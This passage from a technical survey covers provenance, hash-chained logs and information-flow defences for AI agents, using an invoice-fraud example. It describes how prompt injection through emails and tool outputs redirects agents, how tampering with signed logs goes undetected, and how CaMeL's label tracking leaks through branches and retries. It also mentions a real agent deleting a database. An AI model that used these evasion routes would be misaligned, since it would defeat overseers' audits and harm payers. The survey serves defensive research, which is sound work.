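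A safer arrangement lets the source set the highest trust level an item can have, and lets checks on the item only lower it. E2 could then be downgraded for being out of date but not upgraded for sounding official. Raising a level would require a deliberate act by a trusted person or check.

### Expiry dates and contradictions

The six *RAILS* classes do not depend on an item's age, although the paper names stale receipts as a common way for receipt checks to fail. The evidence record therefore needs dates as well as a class.

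The record should hold a start date, an end date and the time of the last check, because an expiry date alone does not show when evidence begins to apply. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues distinguish the date when a legal source becomes known from the date when it applies, and some of their test scenarios use European rules that apply only from December 2027. Similarly, a supplier may give notice in March that its account will change on 1 April. The notice is genuine and current, but it does not justify sending a March payment to the new account.

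Someone may also withdraw an item before it expires. A document issued in January cannot record its own withdrawal in March, so the runtime has to check its status elsewhere. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) proposes a test that uses an external status history. A system fails the test if it silently accepts revoked, stale or conflicting evidence, or if it reports an unresolved conflict as resolved.

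Contradiction is a relation between two items, so it belongs in the record as a link. For the invoice, the link would join E1 to E2, name the supplier's account as the fact in dispute, and show that the dispute is still open. Keeping the link separate from the trust level prevents what happened in the worked score, where a false invoice lowered the score of a genuine record.

Finding contradictions is harder than storing them. As Wang and colleagues point out, it requires comparing meanings, which provenance records cannot do. Code can compare two account numbers exactly, but a person or a model has to interpret the text to notice that "bank change confirmed" conflicts with a supplier record that nobody has changed for three years. If a model identifies the conflict, the link between the two items is itself a model's statement, and the runtime should label it as one.

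### What the tests measured

All three designs have working software, but their tests mostly show that the software follows its own rules. None of the tests shows that a runtime can classify real documents correctly.

*RAILS* tested nine language models on 180 synthetic cases in which they had to judge whether an agent had completed its work. When the agent's own report was the only evidence for defective work, approval rates ranged from 0 to 96.7% across the models. With the class requirement in force, the rate was zero for every model because a self-report could not meet the requirement. The requirement also excludes honest agents that have no stronger evidence. In 30 matched pairs, the honest and defective reports had identical wording, and no model approved the honest ones more often.

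Strict classes can also exclude useful evidence. In cases where only an unsigned note revealed a fault, Claude Opus 4.8 read the notes and caught all but one of the faults, while GPT-5.5 approved half of the defective work. *RAILS* approved none of it, but only because it left those cases undecided.

A larger simulation ran about 1.23 million transactions under attack, and no settlement broke the class requirement. However, the simulation used a preset chance of catching a forgery, and it caught none at the highest attacker skill setting. The lack of violations therefore means the software applied the requirement to the labels it had, even when a label was false.

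*EIO-Agents* comes with three reference evaluations containing 618 claims. A panel of language models made many of the judgements, and the rules rejected 77 of them for citing no admissible evidence. In 70 of those, the panel had relied on quotations that appeared in no source. The software also passes a self-test in which it must detect 31 deliberate defects in a record. None of this measures whether the claims the software marks as proven are true. The author works for the company that maintains the specification and built the tool used for the three evaluations.

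A drawback of the classification is that a panel's judgement can never count as proof, however many of its members agree. In a healthcare evaluation, every behavioural failure was found by the panel, so the rules allowed no recommendation stronger than human review.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report 98.9% accuracy and no wrongly allowed actions on 60,000 synthetic cases, but the answer key encodes the same evidence rules that the system enforces. Removing the whole evidence check cut accuracy to 71.3%, but this removed the scores and the required types together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. Removing only the contradiction check changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

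Another test used 150 constructed scenarios based on European and Austrian rules, which two people labelled independently with complete agreement. The system matched their labels in 80% of cases. In all 30 errors, it sent an action to review that both people would have allowed. Two general-purpose policy engines, OPA and Cedar, also matched 80% of the labels, and the language model Gemma 4 31B matched 97.3%. None of the four wrongly allowed an action. In this test, scoring had no measurable advantage over ordinary policy rules.

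### Who sets the table

The parties to a *RAILS* transaction choose which class of evidence to require, and the protocol enforces their choice even if it is weak. An attacker may therefore find it easier to lower the requirement than to forge the evidence. The paper suggests that marketplaces publish templates with minimum classes that nobody can override, but it leaves open who should certify them.

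*EIO-Agents* defines its types in a public specification. Anyone who wants to change a definition must name the parts affected, allow at least 14 days for public comment, supply working code and get the maintainers' approval. Each evaluation record identifies the version it used by its hash, so a later change cannot silently alter what an old record meant. The maintainers are currently from the author's company, though the paper describes a plan to move to shared governance.

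*VeriWeave Govern* has each organisation write its own policy, and stores a hash of the policy in force with every decision. Before adopting a change, the organisation can rerun old cases under the new policy and list the decisions that would change. For example, a finance department that wanted to stop accepting emailed approvals could see which of last year's payments would have needed human review, and judge whether it has enough staff to do it.

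## What do fingerprints, signatures and lineage chains prove?

Fingerprints, signatures and lineage chains can show that a record has not changed since a certain time, which key signed it and which other records it refers to. They cannot show that the record is true, that anyone had permission to act on it, or that the runtime recorded everything relevant.

### Building the chain

A runtime can protect its records in five steps.

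1. Put the record into a standard form. Two files can hold the same fields in a different order or with different spacing, and hashing them would give different results. Fixed rules, such as the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, remove these differences. The emailed March invoice (E2) needs no such rules because the runtime keeps the exact bytes it received.
2. Hash it. The hash function h produces the fingerprint. The same input always gives the same value, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share one. The runtime stores h(E2) in R2, its record of the email, and then hashes R2 too.
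3. Sign the hash. The runtime signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create one.
4. Include the previous record's hash in the next. If H1 is the hash of the first record, then H2 = h(R2 ‖ H1), H3 = h(R3 ‖ H2), and so on. The runtime signs each of these combined hashes.
5. Anchor the head. After the five invoice items, the latest hash, H5, depends on every record before it. The runtime sends a copy of H5 to a system that the store's administrators cannot alter, such as a timestamping service or a public log that only accepts additions.

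The anchor sets the latest time at which the records could have been created. If the timestamping service received H5 at 16:00, all five records existed by then. The creation time inside each record comes only from the runtime's own clock.

### Changing one digit

Suppose someone later changes one digit of account B's number in the stored email, producing E2′. When the runtime checks the email, it computes h(E2′), which does not match the h(E2) in R2. The mismatch shows that the email has changed, but not which digit. To recover the original number, the company needs another copy of the email.

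A more careful attacker would also replace h(E2) in R2. That changes H2, so the old signature no longer verifies and H3 no longer follows from H2. To hide the change, the attacker has to recompute H3, H4 and H5 and sign them all again.

Computing hashes requires no secret, so anyone who controls the whole store can alter a record and rebuild an unsigned chain from that record onwards. If the records are signed, the attacker also needs the signing key, which is often stored on the same system. The rebuilt chain is as consistent as the original, and only a copy of H5 kept elsewhere can reveal the change.

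| What the attacker controls | What reveals the change |
|---|---|
| The stored email | h(E2′) does not match the h(E2) in R2 |
| The email and R2 | The new H2 does not match its signature, and H3 does not follow from it |
| The whole store | The new hashes have no valid signatures |
| The whole store and the signing key | The new H5 does not match the anchored copy |
| The whole store and the key, before the runtime anchors H5 | Nothing in the records |

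The anchored copy also exposes someone who cuts records off the end of the chain, because the shortened chain is still consistent in itself.

Brömme (2026) argues in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that evidence is weaker when the same people or systems control the agents, the logging, the anchoring keys and the audit. Whoever controls the anchoring can delay it or anchor only the harmless records. Small teams can partly separate control by giving the keys to different people or using an outside audit service. No protection against tampering is reported for the observability and provenance systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed, so trusting their traces means trusting whoever holds them.

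### Recording where an item came from

The hash chain puts R4 after R2, but this order does not show that the model made its summary (E4) from the email (E2). Lineage needs explicit links. The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard represents lineage as a graph of entities (items), activities and agents. An agent in PROV can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

```
E2 (email) --used by--> summarising step --generated--> E4 (summary)
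                              |
                    carried out by the model
```

If the link in E4's record includes h(E2), it points to one exact version of the email, so swapping the email later breaks the link.

Software developers can use a related format, in-toto, to show how they built a program. An in-toto statement identifies one or more subjects by their hashes, gives the type of claim, and contains the claim itself, called the predicate. A signed envelope carries the statement, so any later edit makes the signature check fail.

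*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) adapts this format to coding agents. Both authors work for the software company JFrog. The paper specifies the system but does not report it in operation. When an agent's work becomes a commit (a saved version of the code), the runtime signs a statement about that commit, naming the software that ran the agent and an accountable owner. The statement also includes a hash of each session log, and these logs can contain the agent's prompts, tool calls and results. The owner field is required but the reviewers field is optional, so a valid statement does not imply that anyone reviewed the code.

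A payment system could use the same format, with the payment as the subject and the fingerprints of E1 to E5 in the predicate. Nobody could then add an approval or remove E2 from the list without detection, but the envelope does not prevent someone from deleting the entire statement. Kainan and Hershman handle this by having the delivery platform block any release whose statement is missing or fails verification. That works for software because a commit must pass further steps before release. A payment may have no later step, so the runtime would need to check the evidence before sending the money. It would also need to check that the approval covers the fingerprint of this exact payment.

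### From an execution graph to an evidence view

A complete graph of an agent's run mixes two questions: what happened, and what justified it. Wang and colleagues define a procedure for extracting the second from the first. Their graph has nine relations. Four of them concern the content of items:

- Support: one item justifies a claim or an action.
- Contradict: two items conflict.
- Invalidate: a newer item makes an older one unusable from a certain time.
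- Derive: one item's content is a transformation of another's.

The other five concern the run itself. They record that a step used an item, generated an item, replaced an old version, triggered another step, or depended on an item for its details. PROV has no equivalent of Support or Contradict.

The evidence view keeps the four content relations and drops the other five. Dropping them could hide a route by which content reached a claim, so the procedure first follows the "used" and "generated" links. If these links lead from an item to a claim and nobody has recorded whether the item supports the claim, the procedure adds a "support candidate" link, which means only that the item could have contributed.

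In the invoice case, the summarising step used E2 and generated E4. The evidence view drops the step and adds a candidate link from E2 to E4. A reviewer can then see that "bank change confirmed" may have come from the supplier's email, and that nobody has judged whether the email justifies that claim.

The survey's worked example starts with 20 links. The evidence view keeps seven, drops 13 and adds four candidates. One of the dropped links shows that a tool call depended on a particular parameter, which is the information a safety check needs. Different runs can also produce the same evidence view, so nobody can reconstruct a run from it. A runtime has to keep the full graph to check whether E4 determined the payee's account.

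The links also differ in reliability. The runtime can log which items it gave to a step, but a person or a model has to judge whether an item supports a claim. The least reliable links are those the agent reports about its own work, such as a citation it wrote. Signing the graph protects the links from later changes but doesn't make them more accurate.

### What each mechanism leaves unproved

Brömme's proposal is to state exactly what each piece of evidence can establish. Each claim has six parts:

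claim = (event, property, mechanism, assumptions, limitation, threat scope)

For the finance manager's approval (event E5), a signed record with an anchored hash shows that the company recorded an approval. It protects against someone later altering the approval or denying that it happened. This assumes that only the manager could use the signing key. The record does not by itself show that the manager was entitled to approve the payment.

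The table applies this approach to the invoice. Brömme's model is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested it on a working system.

| Mechanism | What it can show | What it assumes | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of E2 | The stored email matches the one the runtime hashed | The company still has the email | That the invoice is genuine |
| Signature on E5 | Someone signed with the finance manager's key | Nobody else could use the key | That the manager had authority or looked at the account number |
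| Hash of the previous record | The order in which the runtime placed its records | Gaps in the sequence would be noticeable | That one event caused the next |
| Anchored head | The records existed by a certain time | The anchor is independent and still available | When the events happened |
| Logging | The event passed through the logger | Agents cannot bypass the logger | That nothing happened elsewhere |

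Signatures are especially easy to misread because a signed request looks official. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorisation, which establishes whether the sender may take the requested action. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack permission to make a particular payment.

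Completeness is harder to establish than integrity, because an event that nobody recorded leaves nothing to hash. Brömme suggests measuring coverage as C = M / N, where N is the number of events that policy requires the log to contain and M is the number of those events it does contain. Suppose a payment must leave five records: a supplier lookup, an invoice, a purchase record, an approval and the payment call. If the approval is missing, C is 4/5, or 80%. But if the auditor takes N from the log itself, C becomes 4/4 and the missing approval goes undetected. The auditor therefore needs a separate list of expected events, such as a written policy. Even a result of 100% does not show whether the log contains events that nobody foresaw when writing the policy.

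### Two events with one identifier

A hash identifies only what went into it, so the same content recorded twice gets the same hash. This caused a flaw in the software accompanying *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026), which combines several checks on an agent that orders stock. When the agent relies on a defective cost record, the software can substitute an earlier cost that it accepted. The decision record then identifies the write that supplied the substitute.

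The first version computed this identifier from the key and the value alone. For example, if the software stored a cost of 2.50 for the same product on Monday and again on Thursday, both writes would have the same identifier, so an auditor could not tell which one an order had relied on.

An automated review commissioned for the project found that 3,478 substitutions resolved to only 62 identifiers. Many orders can legitimately draw on a single write, so these figures do not show how many substitutions were ambiguous. The hash function worked correctly, but an identifier for content was mistakenly used to identify an event.

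Besanson repaired this with an append-only log. Each write now gets a sequence number, and its identifier is a hash of that number, the key, the value and the day. The log also has an entry for every starting value, so even the first substitution for a product has a source. A test that repeats identical writes confirms that each substitution resolves to one log entry. The software finds that entry by searching back for the latest write with the same key and value, so the link depends on this search rule being right.

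The invoice runtime could make the same mistake with E1. If it looks up the supplier in January and again in March, the database may return identical rows, which would have the same fingerprint. But only the March lookup shows that account A was still on file in March. The runtime therefore needs a fingerprint for the content and a separate identifier for each lookup.

An auditor cannot reconstruct the original evidence from the decision record, because a hash cannot be turned back into the content that produced it. The auditor has to retrieve the content from a store, hash it and compare the result with the recorded hash, which is possible only while the store still exists. The reviews also corrected an earlier draft's claim that the evidence could be reconstructed from the record.

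### Having records and being able to answer from them

A company can have intact, signed logs that look complete and still be unable to answer an auditor's question. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that such logs are sufficient. A firewall log, for example, may show that the runtime allowed a tool call, but it does not record what the call did to the target system. In one of Solozobov's examples, Replit's agent deleted a database in July 2025. The records documented the deletion, but no single record showed which rules had authorised it.

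The Decision Evidence Maturity Model therefore checks the evidence for one decision at a time, property by property. It asks about eight properties:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what the agent was allowed to do and what it did
- which policy applied
- what the decision was based on
- which data and resources it touched
- which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use
- how strongly the records are verified

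The answers feed into five maturity levels, from ad hoc to continuously attested. Solozobov ran the method on 140 synthetic scenarios and three public incidents, and the evidence was between 53.6% and 100% complete. He says these figures demonstrate that the software runs, but don't validate the model.

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026), a companion benchmark, measures how often simple methods accept insufficient records. It has 64 synthetic cases, covering eight kinds of record under eight conditions. The records are complete in one condition. In the other seven, the software damages them, for example by removing the policy evidence or making the identities conflict.

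| Method | When it accepts the records | Cases accepted | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace present | A trace is linked to the decision | 56 | 48 |
| Schema present | A record has a valid format | 56 | 48 |
| Ledger present | A signed, hash-chained or similar entry exists | 40 | 32 |
| Checklist | Four kinds of document are all present | 8 | 0 |
| Specialised validator | The main record passes the rules for its own kind | 8 | 0 |
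| Property scorer | Every required property has enough evidence | 8 | 0 |

The ledger result is the most relevant to hash chains. The ledger method accepted all eight cases with no policy evidence and all eight with conflicting identities, because each case still contained a signed or chained entry.

The 75% error rate of the first two methods does not indicate how common the problem is in practice. Solozobov designed 56 of the 64 cases to be insufficient, so a method that accepted every case would have had an error rate of 87.5%. He also deliberately chose weak methods for comparison.

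The benchmark gives less support to the property scorer. It accepted the same number of cases as the checklist and the specialised validator, and none of the three made a mistake on whole cases. The scorer is also supposed to identify which property lacks evidence, but it judged only 56.25% of the properties correctly, and guessing between "sufficient" and "insufficient" would get about half of them right. On what the agent was allowed to do and what it did, the scorer was right in only 16 of 64 cases. The same person designed the model, the benchmark and the scorer, and a fixed set of rules produced the correct answers. The results support the conclusion that having a log is not enough, but they do not show that this scorer can reliably find what is missing.

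### Storage, speed and privacy

Neither Brömme nor Kainan and Hershman report measured overhead. A SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 bytes. Most of the storage is for the original emails, tool results and session logs, which an auditor needs to check the hashes against.

Speed matters most in anchoring. Sending every record to an outside service gives precise times, but it costs more and makes the agent wait if the runtime needs confirmation before acting. The usual alternative is a Merkle tree. The runtime hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, remains. It anchors only the root. With 1,024 records there are ten rounds of pairing, so a verifier who has one record needs ten other hashes, or 320 bytes, to check that it belongs under the root.

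If the runtime batches records and anchors them once an hour, someone who controls both the store and the signing key has up to an hour to rewrite a record undetected. A company could anchor records of large payments immediately and batch the rest. Brömme recommends making this choice an explicit policy rather than a hidden detail of the software.

Keeping a complete session log can conflict with privacy, because the log may contain customers' messages, bank details and other personal data that the company must later delete. If the company stores the content outside the chain and only its hash inside, it can delete an email without breaking the chain, but nobody can then check what the email contained.

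A hash can also reveal a short secret. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can quickly hash them all to find the match. The company can prevent this by hashing the number together with a long random value that it keeps private. Even then, publishing an anchor for every event can reveal when and how often the company's agents act, which is another reason to anchor events in batches.

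## What happens to trust when items are combined or copied?

A value made from several sources takes the lowest of their trust levels and keeps all of their origins. If the runtime makes v from x₁ to xₙ, then

τ(v) = min(τ(x₁), …, τ(xₙ))

O(v) = O(x₁) ∪ … ∪ O(xₙ)

where τ is the trust level and O is the set of origins. An exact copy has only one source, so it keeps the original's level and origins.

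Suppose the agent writes a payment note with the amount from the delivery record (E3, tool output) and the account number from the emailed invoice (E2, external). The note is labelled external, and its origins are the purchasing system and the supplier's email. If the email later turns out to be forged, the company can use the origins to find everything made from that email. The rule is cautious because a single label for the whole note cannot show that the amount is still as reliable as it was in E3.

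Under this rule, the order in which items are combined doesn't matter, and trust can never rise. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove both properties in *APPA* for a system that checks agents' tool calls. With four trust levels, a conversation's trust can fall at most three times. If the agent reads the open web, trust usually falls to the lowest level in one step.

### How one email lowers everything

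*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to an agent's whole conversation. The paper's system, Microsoft's FIDES, labels data for secrecy as well as trust. Its basic form has only two trust levels, trusted and untrusted.

They start with a simple planner that keeps one label for the entire conversation history. Here is how it would handle the March invoice.

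| Step | What happens | History afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks the agent to pay the invoice | Trusted |
| 2 | The model requests a mailbox search, and the runtime allows it | Trusted |
| 3 | The search returns E2, which is untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | The model looks up the supplier record and gets account A | Untrusted |
| 5 | The model requests a payment of 4,800 to account A | The runtime refuses |

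In step 4, even the result of the database lookup is untrusted, because the model requested it after reading the email, which may have influenced which record it chose. In step 5, the payment call and all its arguments are also untrusted, because they take the label of the history that produced them. The policy allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments are trusted, so the runtime blocks the payment even though the account is correct.

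### Keeping untrusted results in variables

FIDES avoids this by hiding any result that would lower the history's label. The runtime stores the text of the email in its own memory and shows the model only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`. Trusted fields stay visible. The history therefore remains trusted after the search, and the later lookup of account A is trusted too.

The model can still use the hidden text by putting the variable's name in a tool call. The runtime replaces the name with the value just before running the call, and the value keeps its own label. If the user asks the agent to forward the invoice to the finance manager, the policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body.

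If the agent needs to know what the text says, it can reveal the variable, which lowers the history's label as before, or it can send the text to a separate model that has no tools and store the answer in a new variable. The separate model's summary is still untrusted, and an attacker can corrupt it, for example by telling that model to return an empty summary. But the main model never reads the attack, so the attacker cannot use it to choose the next tool call.

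This is not enough when the next step depends on the text. In that case, FIDES is designed to let the planner request a yes-or-no answer and reveal only that answer. The label records the answer's form, so a policy can accept an untrusted "yes" while rejecting untrusted free text. This limits the email's influence to one bit, but if the question is whether the supplier has changed banks, a fraudster only needs the answer to be yes. Kravchenko and colleagues note that in their own system, too, checking the form of a restricted answer does not ensure that it is true.

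Hiding evidence can also make the model miss relevant facts. With E2 in a variable, the model may pay account A without noticing that the invoice names account B. Similarly, in Costa and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transactions' subject lines were hidden, so the model judged by amount alone, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed this because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision, even though the agent had acted without reading much of the relevant evidence.

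### Writing the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presents CaMeL, which sets the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. As Girrens and Wang explain, one model turns the user's request into a program. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot change the program. For the invoice, the program might look like this:

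```
invoice = find_email("March invoice")
amount  = ask_second_model(invoice, "What amount is due?")
account = look_up_supplier("Acme").account
pay(account, amount)
```

Text in the email can't add a fifth line, but it still determines the amount. It would also determine the account if the third line read the account number from the invoice.

CaMeL attaches a record to each value showing where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has a policy that checks these records. For example, the policy for a `pay` tool could require that the account number come from the supplier database. The protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

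### What AgentDojo measured

Both systems became known for their results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. The tester pairs user tasks with attack goals from the same environment and plants the attack in data the agent will read. Code then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attack goal.

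Costa and colleagues ran the benchmark in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for the history, with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted results in variables recovered some of the task completions lost to the policy, except in the travel tasks. Many travel tools were allowed to run on untrusted data, so the simple planner lost no completions there, while GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Some of the other losses were intended. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right steps depend on what the agent finds, and several of these require it to read a file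 and follow the instructions inside.

The plain agent carried out 152 attacks. With the policy on, none succeeded against either of the other two agents. These counts exclude cases that a manual review found the benchmark had misjudged or the policy permitted. With the policy off, FIDES let 21 attacks through because the model could reveal the hidden text.

The zero is less impressive than it looks. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the benchmark. A company has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write.

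Later results for CaMeL come from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which presents a competing system, *SARA*. SARA separates what prompted an action from what authorises it. The paper tested both systems with two small models, and also used AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent discovers along the way. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, then the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

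| Benchmark and model | No defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 72.5 / 15.8 | 40.9 / 0.11 | 66.7 / 0.06 |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7 / 33.3 | 71.7 / 0.28 | 81.2 / 0.62 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 65.0 / 16.1 | 25.3 / 0.12 | 56.0 / 0.17 |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.0 / 30.9 | 49.4 / 0.21 | 67.1 / 0.63 |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in every setting, but the loss in performance varied widely. The loss was largest on AgentDyn, as expected for a system that writes its plan before seeing any data.

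AgentDojo is now of limited use for testing defences on new models. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their 2026 tests because frontier models already resist its attack texts without any defence. They instead tested two configurations of FIDES on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks based on a list of common threats to agents, using GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. At most 3.3% of attacks on FIDES succeeded with normal prompts, and between 5.0% and 30.8% succeeded with prompts that encouraged the models to follow embedded instructions. No attack succeeded against their own system. However, they wrote the policies for both FIDES configurations, and one of those policies left the path from the agent's memory to the user unchecked. The results show how much depends on the policy and are weak evidence against the design of FIDES in general.

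### Which inputs influenced the output?

A model's output may depend on anything in its context, so a label that never overstates trust must be set to the lowest trust level of anything in that context. If the model has read forty trusted records and one stranger's email, everything it writes afterwards must be labelled external, including a sentence copied word for word from a trusted record. Once every item is labelled external, the label no longer helps anyone decide what to rely on.

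A narrower label requires claiming that some of the inputs didn't matter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating flows inside a model as an open research challenge. One approach, which Costa and colleagues credit to Siddiqui and colleagues, estimates which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If the email is left out, the new response cannot have copied anything from it, so the label is much better founded than a guess about the first response. But the email was present when the messages were selected, so an attacker might still influence which ones remain. FIDES can accept labels from such a method, although its tests did not use one.

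FIDES and CaMeL both hide text, such as an email, in variables to keep it out of the model's context, so its trust level doesn't have to be combined with that of other items there. The drawback is that the model can't see evidence in the hidden text.

### Influence without copying

Untrusted data can also affect a value without being copied into it, by deciding which branch of a program runs. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL can leak a secret bank balance this way. The program below applies the same pattern to trust, assuming a runtime that updates a variable's label only when it executes an assignment.

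```
pending  = True
approved = True
if email_says_approved: pending = False
if pending: approved = False
if approved: release_payment()
```

If the email claims that the payment has approval, the third line sets `pending` to false and labels it untrusted. The runtime then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `approved` stays true and keeps its original trusted label. The last line releases the payment because `approved` is true and trusted. If the email makes no such claim, `approved` becomes false and the payment isn't released. The email alone therefore decides the outcome, but when the payment is released, the label on `approved` doesn't record the email's influence.

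Garby and colleagues found another gap in CaMeL outside the part that tracks labels. When the policy blocks a program, an ordinary retry loop runs the agent again. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and because nothing tracks the loop, an attacker can repeat the process to recover the whole secret. FIDES deliberately does not track what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's tool calls. Preventing such leaks completely would mean blocking almost any public action after the agent had read something secret.

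The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of a computation passes labels on. The conversation also has a label, which covers every message sent to the model. A program can copy the conversation for a side task and then discard the copy, or clear the conversation, so the programmer decides where to isolate untrusted text. A program can raise a value's trust only with an explicit command, which an auditor can search for.

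The researchers gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted inputs cannot affect trusted results except through such commands. The guarantee does not cover what a program might reveal by failing to finish. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Attacks on the new agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

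### Tools that nobody has labelled

A company may connect a new tool before deciding how far to trust it, so the tool's results arrive without a trust label. Treating them as trusted is dangerous, but treating them as untrusted may stop useful work. Kravchenko and colleagues leave the level open, and their runtime records the lowest level established so far and lists the sources whose level is still unknown.

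Suppose the agent calls a new parcel-tracking tool to confirm that the supplier's goods arrived. It can use the result to draft a message without a trust level, but the policy requires one for a payment. When the agent requests a payment, the runtime looks for an approved procedure to assign the result a trust level, up to a maximum the company has set in advance for that procedure. If no procedure applies, the runtime refuses the payment. Assigning a level this way cannot raise the trust level of anything else in the conversation, but the procedure may still give the result too high a level.

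A tool can also read and send data in a single call. In one of *APPA*'s test cases, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A runtime that checks only the current label would allow the call and detect the problem only after the email was sent. Before running a tool, *APPA* therefore works out what the label would become, and it checks the actual result afterwards.

When the agent has to read text such as a web page, *APPA* can create a temporary copy of the conversation to read it. The copy starts with the same label as the original and returns only a few fields in an agreed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level. The runtime then discards the copy. If policy accepts the returned fields, the main conversation keeps its level. Disabling these copies reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on the paper's long office tasks from 88% to 56.5%, and no attacks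 succeeded with or without them. Discarding a copy does not undo its actions in the outside world, such as sending an email.

### A value that keeps coming back

A planted value can start to look legitimate when a later tool call returns it. Suppose an email tells the agent to forward a report to a certain address. The agent ignores the request, but later runs a contact search that returns the same address. A check that accepts values from earlier successful tool calls would then let the agent send the report there.

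*SARA* has a rule against this. When outside text proposes an action, a separate model records the tool, argument and value that the text suggests. If the agent later uses that value in that role, the value's reappearance in the history does not count as support, and the user's own request must support it independently. In the example, the agent may send the report to the address only if the user's request covers doing so.

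*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* measured the effect by removing the rule. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.06% to 0.65% on AgentDojo (from about 2 to about 23 of 3,528) and from 0.17% to 0.75% on AgentDyn. The rate of completed tasks barely changed. Ignoring the history altogether would be too strict, because agents need values such as file identifiers that they can learn only by searching. When the researchers removed all evidence from earlier successful calls, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 53% of user tasks under attack, down from 63%.

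The rule depends on a model detecting that a text proposes an action. An address that appears only as contact information counts as ordinary data, and an account number printed on an invoice might too. *SARA* also clears its records at the end of each task, so it would not detect a value that an attacker planted during an earlier task.

### Derivation and corroboration

Items corroborate each other when they support the same claim and neither is made from the other. For example, a bank's letter and a supplier's signed statement might both confirm account A. Together they justify more confidence than either does alone, so taking the minimum of their trust levels would understate the support for the claim.

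*RAILS* uses different operations for copied and combined items. An item that passes through several hands takes the class of the weakest link. If an agent reposts an attested test log through a channel that carries only the agent's own reports, the log drops from ATT to SELF. A verifier, a program or person that judges whether the work meets the agreement, is also limited by the weakest evidence it relied on. If it relied on a witness's signature (WIT) and an outside receipt (REC), its evidence has class SIGN, the highest class below both.

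When several verifiers have each met the required class, *RAILS* summarises their evidence with a join, which is the lowest class at or above all of theirs. For example, the join of WIT and REC is ATT, which ranks above both. Security papers also use "join" for the minimum rule, because many of them order labels from least to most restricted.

| Required class | Evidence | Verifiers that count | Combined class |
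|---|---|---|---|
| SIGN | One verifier relies on WIT, another on REC | Both | ATT |
| ATT | One verifier relies on WIT, another on REC | Neither | None |
| SIGN | One verifier relies on both items | The one verifier | SIGN or ATT |

In the first row, the combined evidence is classed as ATT, though neither item earned that class. ATT means that a hardened machine attested to something, and no such machine was involved. This does not release money improperly because, as the second row shows, each verifier has to meet the required class before the join. Two weaker items therefore cannot be combined to meet a requirement for attestation.

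The third row has two possible answers because *RAILS* describes the join in two ways. Its formula joins the classes of all the items, which gives ATT. The paper also says that the software combines verifiers by joining the verifiers' own classes, which gives SIGN.

The error could still cause trouble later, because the signed decision includes the combined class. Another company that requires ATT might read the decision and assume an attestation exists. Recording "WIT and REC" would be more accurate and still show that two different sources agreed.

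### When the supplier record came from an email

The minimum rule matters most when an item looks more trustworthy than its sources. In the original invoice case, the supplier record (E1) gives account A and the invoice (E2) gives account B, so the conflict is visible. Suppose instead that an email announced new bank details last week and an agent copied them into the supplier database. E1 now also gives account B, so it no longer conflicts with the invoice.

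If the runtime assigns trust by location, E1 is trusted because it comes from the company's own database, so a trusted record appears to support the payment to account B. Under the minimum rule, the account field in E1 is external because its value came from an email. Other fields, such as the supplier's tax number, can keep their higher trust level if the runtime labels each field separately.

In the formal model of FIDES, a tool that writes data passes on the labels of everything that went into the call, so the database field would become untrusted as soon as it was updated. In the FIDES tests, however, small wrapper programs assigned labels each time a tool read data. A wrapper that treated the whole supplier table as trusted would label information from last week's email as trusted. The database therefore has to store the label with the value.

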